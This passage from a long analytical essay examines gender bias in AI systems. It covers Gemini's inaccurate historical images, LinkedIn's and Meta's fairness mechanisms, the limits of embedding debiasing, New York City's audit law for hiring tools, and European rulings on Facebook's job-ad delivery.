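But the same test applies to the women's complaints, and being upset is not the same as losing status. Wang and colleagues found that stereotyped errors upset women, but didn't find a change in how people treat women, which matters more on Fraser's account. Their participants saw the errors in a single short session, and the team thinks such effects probably build up over years. So the case for showing 35 women instead of 44 depends on a plausible long-term benefit that nobody has measured. Women's distress at stereotyped errors is better established and gives companies a good reason to correct mistakes, but an accurate page of nurses has no mistakes to correct.

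### Gemini's nineteenth-century senators

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot began producing historically inaccurate pictures. It drew German soldiers of the Second World War as people of colour. When asked for "a US senator from the 1800s", it returned what appeared to be Black and Native American women, according to The Verge's *Google apologizes for “missing the mark” after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024). The first woman senator, who was white, did not serve until 1922.

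Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a fix. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want players of only one type, but that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Fortune (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a leaked letter that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable".

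The episode is strong evidence against requiring equal numbers of men and women for every request, which would have made 25 of 50 nineteenth-century senators women. Critics often go further and treat it as proof that systems should show the world as it is. But it is much weaker evidence against aiming for equal standing, because pictures of women senators don't serve that aim. They hide the fact that the Senate had no women at the time, and people can't object to an exclusion they don't know about. The Verge similarly argued that the pictures erased a real history of discrimination. For this request, someone following Fraser and someone following Urchs would both show 50 men.

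The senators also illustrate Katzman and colleagues' point that repairing one representational harm can worsen another. Making the tags on pictures of different groups more alike reduces stereotyping, but it can also deny that belonging to a group has shaped people's lives, which is a form of erasure. They cite the real case of Tumblr, a blogging site that banned "adult content" and also removed posts from queer communities as a result. The page of nurses has the same problem on a smaller scale, because showing 44 women may stereotype the job, while showing 25 hides how much of the work women do.

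Gemini's failure was extreme, but models still respond inconsistently to requests for diversity. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) asked five models for pictures of chief executives, nurses and three other roles, then added requests for diversity to the prompts. Some models produced a more varied mix, some hardly changed, and others overcorrected until everyone looked alike.

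#### Trust and the right to decide

Even a well-chosen departure from the facts could make users trust a company less. Someone who learns that a search engine has adjusted the gender balance of its results for nurses may wonder whether it has adjusted other results too, even ones it left alone. Engelmann and Susser accept that reliability and trust could outweigh the benefits of such departures in some cases.

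The other objection is that nobody has given a search company the authority to decide what equal standing requires. Engelmann and Susser reply that the public should settle such questions by argument, since Fraser held that no metric or method could calculate participatory parity. They don't say what should happen while the public disagrees, as it does now. In an executive order (Federal Register, 2025), the US president criticized a model for changing the "race or sex of historical figures" and blamed training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. The objection about authority also applies to a government that tells companies what counts as accurate, because it too is claiming authority over what people see.

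Leaving the results alone is also a choice, and software that learns from users' preference for stereotyped pages may then exaggerate the real proportions without anyone intending it. Matching the real proportions has a practical advantage because outsiders can check the page against a published figure, while there is not yet any way to check a claim that showing 35 women serves equality better than showing 44.

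Some of the conflict goes away if systems respond more closely to what the user asked. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) separates questions about how the world is from questions about how it should be. Many common bias tests don't specify which kind of question they contain. Of the 37 language model test sets the team reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. A model trained to do well on those tests could easily give the wrong answer when a difference is real. The team reports that Claude, for example, said that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women.

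Someone who asks for pictures of "nurses in a London hospital in 1900" wants facts, so the pictures should be accurate. A health service that wants to recruit men can reasonably ask for a poster with equal numbers of men and women. The word "nurse" alone doesn't show which kind of picture the user wants. For that search, a search engine could show a somewhat mixed page of pictures and print the actual share of nurses who are women, 88%, above them. That would answer much of the objection about trust, although the figure could be lost when someone copies a picture into, say, a school presentation.

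## What technical remedies and laws can reach

A search company can, on its own, show the actual share of nurses who are women above its search results for nurses. Changing who sees a job advertisement is harder because the result depends on the platform, the employer and every other advertiser bidding for the same people. Engineers have still made more progress on allocation than on depiction or the links within a network, largely because they can set a numerical target for allocation.

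### A minimum share of women in each ranking

*Constrained selection* means choosing the highest-scoring candidates subject to a minimum number from each group. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a version that LinkedIn built into its search tool for recruiters. The software calculates the share *p* of members matching a search who are women, then includes at least *p* × *k* women, rounded down, among the first *k* results. If *p* is 0.4, for example, the top five results must include at least two women.

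| Position | Women required so far | By score alone | With the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | Man, 95 | Man, 95 |
| 2 | 0 | Man, 93 | Man, 93 |
| 3 | 1 | Man, 92 | Woman, 89 |
| 4 | 1 | Man, 90 | Man, 92 |
| 5 | 2 | Woman, 89 | Woman, 87 |

The top five now includes two women instead of one, and the average score drops only from 91.8 to 91.2.

In LinkedIn's live test, the number of searches with representative results rose almost threefold without hurting the company's business measures. LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all its recruiters. The test is good evidence about what recruiters see, but it doesn't show whether more women got jobs. Behzad, Devic and colleagues, who audited the tool from outside for both gender and race, still found minority groups under-represented near the top of many searches. A minimum of this kind permits some under-representation there. In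 the table, it requires no women in the first two places, where recruiters are most likely to look.

### Meta's system for evening out delivery

Meta created its Variance Reduction System as a result of a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements, and voluntarily extended it to advertisements for jobs and credit. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* explains how the system works.

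The *eligible ratio* for women is their share of all the advertising that people in the chosen audience saw on Meta in the previous 30 days. The *delivery ratio* is women's share of the showings of one particular advertisement. The system tries to reduce the gap between the two:

Variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − delivered share of men| + |eligible share of women − delivered share of women|)

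Variance here means half the sum of the gaps between each gender's eligible ratio and its share of the showings, not the statistical measure. If the eligible ratio is 50% for each gender, but men receive 40% of an advertisement's showings and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Meta would have to move a tenth of the showings from women to men to close the gap. While the advertisement runs, the system keeps measuring the variance and raises or lowers the bid for each possible viewer. It can therefore counteract a skew whether the cause is the price of reaching women or a prediction about what they will click on.

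Under the settlement, Meta had to keep gender variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times. An outside reviewer checks the calculations, but only with figures that Meta supplies.

The external evaluation included its own test of six advertisements, for things such as golf, a hair product and a university. Each ran both normally and with a "housing" label that switched the system on. The system reduced variance, but gender variance was usually low even without it, at below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it.

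Alongside this improvement, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system on, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. For the hair product, both of the groups being compared saw less of the advertisement in four of six comparisons, an outcome called *levelling down*. Suppose an advertisement used to reach 600 women and 400 men and now reaches 390 of each. The gap has gone, but 220 fewer people know about the opportunity, including 10 fewer men.

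The settlement also counts showings instead of people. If equal numbers of men and women were eligible to see an advertisement, and 100 men saw it once each while one woman saw it 100 times, the variance would be zero.

For job advertisements, the voluntary version seems weaker. When the team labelled the hair-product advertisement as employment, Black users made up 55–60% of its audience, compared with 43–44% under the housing label and 60–65% with the system off. That comparison measured race and used a single advertisement that wasn't for a job, so it can't show how well the system balances the audience for real job advertisements between women and men.

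Levelling down isn't inevitable. When the team split an advertisement's budget between groups, the advertisement reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than it did under Meta's system. But advertisers may not be able to do this, since Facebook refused to let Lambrecht and Tucker run separate campaigns for women and men.

### Subtracting gender from a model

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a remedy for stereotyped word embeddings along with their measurements. They found the direction *g* that best separates "she" from "he" and similar pairs of words. For each word *w* that ought to be neutral, they subtracted the part that lies along that direction:

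*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*

Here *g* has length 1. In the invented embedding below, each word has only two numbers, and the first is its position along the gender direction.

| Word | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nurse | (−0.4, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| receptionist | (−0.5, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| captain | (0.4, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |
| maestro | (0.5, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |

After the subtraction, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". In the real embedding, crowd workers judged 19% of the generated analogies to be stereotypes before the subtraction and 6% after it.

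But "nurse" is still next to "receptionist" in the table and far from "captain". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found the same pattern in real embeddings. They took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and had a program sort the cleaned versions into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the cleaning. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words also predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with about 89% accuracy.

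Subtracting the gender direction from a word embedding does not remove the bias, because gender affects other directions too. Writers use "nurse" and "receptionist" in similar sentences partly because women have long done both jobs, and the two words remain similar after their link to "she" is removed. Whether this does any harm depends on the program that uses the embedding, since Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that bias in an embedding did not reliably predict bias in a task.

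Developers of current language models rely mainly on alignment training and instructions to reduce bias. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues tested eight models that had received alignment training. They asked each model to match every word in a list with one of two names, such as a woman's and a man's. The models made stereotyped pairings even though they did well on standard tests of open prejudice. Training had apparently changed the models' explicit statements about women more than the associations they made with women.

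Researchers have also returned to subtraction as a remedy. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen job applicants and added realistic details to the request, such as a description of the company's culture. The models favoured women and Black applicants, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, and instructions to avoid bias didn't reliably remove these gaps. Karvonen and Marks then found and neutralised the directions that represent gender and race in the numbers open models compute as they process text. This typically reduced the gaps to under 1%, and they never exceeded 2.5%.

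This result is better than the one for word embeddings, but it comes from a different test. Karvonen and Marks measured a model's decisions, so a treated model might still make every surgeon in its stories a man. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an employer who rents a commercial model doesn't have.

### Loosening the clusters in a network

*Exploration* reserves some places in a feed for content that the user's record doesn't predict. Suppose a site shows a woman 50 videos a day and reserves five places, divided evenly among 20 subjects. A defence video will appear in those places about once every four days. If she clicks on one defence video in ten, her first click will take about 40 days. Pooling her clicks with those of similar users could shorten the delay, but matching similar users is also how closed clusters form.

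Another remedy changes which people a site suggests as contacts. A site could correct the random-walk method's bias towards popular people by dividing the number of routes to each person by the number of contacts that person already has. Someone with 100 contacts and 20 routes would score 0.2, while someone with five contacts and three routes would score 0.6 and move ahead. This weakens the advantage of being popular, which the glass-ceiling model depends on, without using anyone's gender. But users may have good reasons to want popular contacts.

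The best field evidence that such changes matter comes from LinkedIn. In *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022), Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues analysed experiments in which the company varied its "People You May Know" suggestions for more than 20 million members over five years. Members moved to new jobs more often when the suggestions led them to moderately weak ties, people with whom they shared few contacts. A site can therefore affect people's careers by changing whom it suggests, but the experiments weren't designed to test whether a new rule would narrow a gap between women and men. The evidence on that question is still mostly from simulations, such as the one in which Ferraro and colleagues moved male musicians down a list.

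### New York City's impact ratio

A common argument is that the law protects women against allocative harm but does little about representational or structural harm. New York City's rules on hiring software are a good test of the first part, because they concern only who gets selected.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. This is the ratio of selection rates used earlier, except that the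 auditor compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate.

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.979.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, the regulators' warning level. None of those low ratios came from comparing women and men alone. This fits the hiring experiments in which language models showed small average gaps or slightly favoured women, but the audits are weaker evidence than they look.

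One reason is missing data. The city's example also mentions 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, and the calculation leaves them out. Gerchick and colleagues show how much such people could matter. If *x* people are missing, the selection rate for women must lie between these limits:

women selected ÷ (women who applied + *x*) and (women selected + *x*) ÷ (women who applied + *x*)

In the example, the limits for the women's rate are 555 ÷ 1,431, or 39%, and 805 ÷ 1,431, or 56%. If the men's rate stays the same, the women's true ratio could range from 0.81 to 1.17. These extremes apply only if all the missing people are women, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely. But 83% of the audits had missing data, and some had more people missing than counted.

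Auditors may also combine data from several employers and kinds of job, which can hide bias. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and 35 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for care jobs. In each field, the lower selection rate is 0.7 times the higher one, but the combined data show 85 of 200 selected for each sex, a ratio of 1. The models in the *PNAS* résumé study could pass an audit this way, because their biases also ran in opposite directions in different occupations.

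For tools that give scores, the city replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The ten applicants described earlier show how this measure can mislead. The women all had middling scores, and the median for the whole group is 74.5. Three of the five women score above it but only two of the five men do, so the women's ratio is 1 and the men's is 0.67. The audit would suggest a bias against men, even though an employer who interviewed the top two applicants would see no women.

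About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data instead of real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found examples in which the auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function, so the results couldn't show how the tool treats women.

#### A law without a pass mark

An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city's guidance doesn't require employers to act on the results. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a rejected applicant could try to use the figures in court. Local Law 144's penalties are for skipping the audit or the notices. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately.

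Employers can also largely decide whether the law covers them. The law applies if they rely on a tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives equal weight to the tool's score, a test and an interview isn't covered. When an employer publishes no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it has broken the law or decided that the law doesn't apply, which is the problem *Null Compliance* (2024) is named after. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

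New York City has done little to check whether employers comply with its law on AI hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report in which the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 at the same companies. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes, and the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

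### Two decisions on Facebook's job advertisements

European equality bodies have gone further in holding a platform responsible for its algorithm. The campaign group Global Witness bought Facebook advertisements for real vacancies in six countries. According to HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, men made up 91% of the audience for mechanics' jobs and women about 79% of the audience for preschool teaching. Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann says in an October 2026 interview, Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, that the advertisements used gender-neutral wording and pictures.

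On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* identifies the decision as Opinion 2025-17. The reasoning had several steps, which the complainants' lawyers set out in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*:

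1. Showing people job advertisements is a service, so equal-treatment law applies to it.
2. Global Witness's results were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination.
3. Meta then had to rebut the presumption and didn't.
4. Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to neutralise what it finds.

A researcher might object to the second step because Global Witness didn't control for qualifications, whereas Imana and colleagues did by using pairs of similar jobs. But a presumption is provisional, and it leaves the question of qualifications to the company, which has the data to answer it.

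The fourth step shows that allocative and representational harms can be hard to separate. The allocative harm was that women saw fewer vacancies for mechanics, but the institute was concerned that an unmonitored algorithm can promote stereotypes. This suggests that it wanted to protect women from more than lost vacancies.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options. Neither body can fine Meta, so their decisions matter mainly as support for a later court case and as public pressure.

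### When nobody intended the difference

Both decisions depend on indirect discrimination, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects. The American equivalent, disparate impact, has lost much of its federal support. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*). Supporters of the order argue that such rules push employers to balance their workforces by race and sex to avoid being sued.

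The order can't repeal the Civil Rights Act, which has expressly covered disparate impact in employment since 1991. A woman can still sue an employer herself, but she would have to discover the pattern and pay for the statistics. Enforcing only the ban on intentional discrimination would also miss many disparities in advertising. For example, when a household goods shop outbids an employer for ad space shown to women, fewer women see the job ad, even though neither business intends to exclude them.

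The 1991 amendments can also obstruct a remedy. They forbid employers from altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of sex. An employer that copied LinkedIn's minimum when ranking its own applicants might therefore be sued for trying to prevent a disparate impact.

Some states are moving the other way. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026 and requires employers to tell people when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). New York has amended its human rights law on disparate impact. Under the test, according to JD Supra, an employer must show that a practice is a business necessity and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. An employer who ignored a cheap technical fix could therefore find it harder to claim that the biased system was necessary.

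So the first half of the claim is overstated. American and European law recognises allocative harm, but women have gained only an audit with no pass mark, two decisions without fines, and a federal right that the government has largely stopped enforcing for them.

### European duties that don't require a victim

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses allocative harms more directly than representational ones. It classes recruitment software as high-risk, expressly including software that targets job advertisements. Providers of such systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. It is too early to see results under either timetable. The makers of the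 most powerful general models must assess systemic risks, but the Act contains no specific test for whether an image generator draws every surgeon as a man.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year the systemic risks arising from their design, including their recommender and advertising systems. The listed risks include discrimination and gender-based violence. Platforms must reduce the risks they find, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Because no woman has to show that she lost a job or even saw a particular post, the Act could in principle reach structural bias, which may not appear in any single person's feed.

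Each platform writes its own assessment, and the Act doesn't say how to measure a skewed network. Tan and colleagues' female-coded accounts received extra political videos, which YouTube could cite as evidence that its feeds don't disadvantage women.

The Act also requires very large platforms to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Meta offered a chronological feed, but that it was hard to find and switched off when the user closed the app. On 2 October 2025, an Amsterdam court in preliminary proceedings ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep it on once a user had chosen it, according to DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025).

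When a woman chooses such a feed, her clicks no longer narrow what she is shown. The feed still depends on whom she follows, and she may already follow mostly women because of her own choices and years of earlier suggestions. The case wasn't about gender, and it provides no evidence on whether women's and men's feeds become more alike when people switch.

Equality law has also been applied to algorithms that match people with each other. In September 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that the dating app Breeze could and should change its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination. That case concerned ethnic origin, but an algorithm that rarely matched women with certain people would raise a similar question.

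### Laws about how women appear

Vijeyarasa (2023), in *Gendered Harms and the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, compared existing and proposed AI laws in several countries and concluded that the vast majority did not deal adequately with gendered harms. The most promising examples came from the EU, Canada and Brazil, though Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. The article also describes a repair that no law required. The Brazilian bank Bradesco had a chatbot with a woman's name, BIA, that received 95,000 offensive messages in 2020. The following year, Bradesco and UNESCO changed the chatbot's replies to object to abuse.

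Older rules outside AI law also restrict how men and women are depicted. Since June 2019, Britain's advertising code has banned gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence. One of the first advertisements to break the rule, for a Volkswagen car, showed men as astronauts and an athlete, and a woman sitting beside a pram. The Advertising Standards Authority objected to the contrast between the roles, although nobody in the advertisement said anything demeaning. EU law also forbids advertising on television and video services to include or promote sex discrimination.

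Legislators have acted most firmly against fake sexual images, most of which show women. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. An EU directive of 2024 requires member states to criminalise similar conduct by June 2027. These laws protect women even if they have not lost a job or money.

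The law can therefore reach representational harm when somebody publishes a depiction of a particular person or a particular advertisement. It reaches much less of the harm that builds up across many pictures that are each acceptable. The British rule would still have applied to Volkswagen's advertisement if the company had made it with an image generator, but not to the millions of other astronauts that the generator drew as men.
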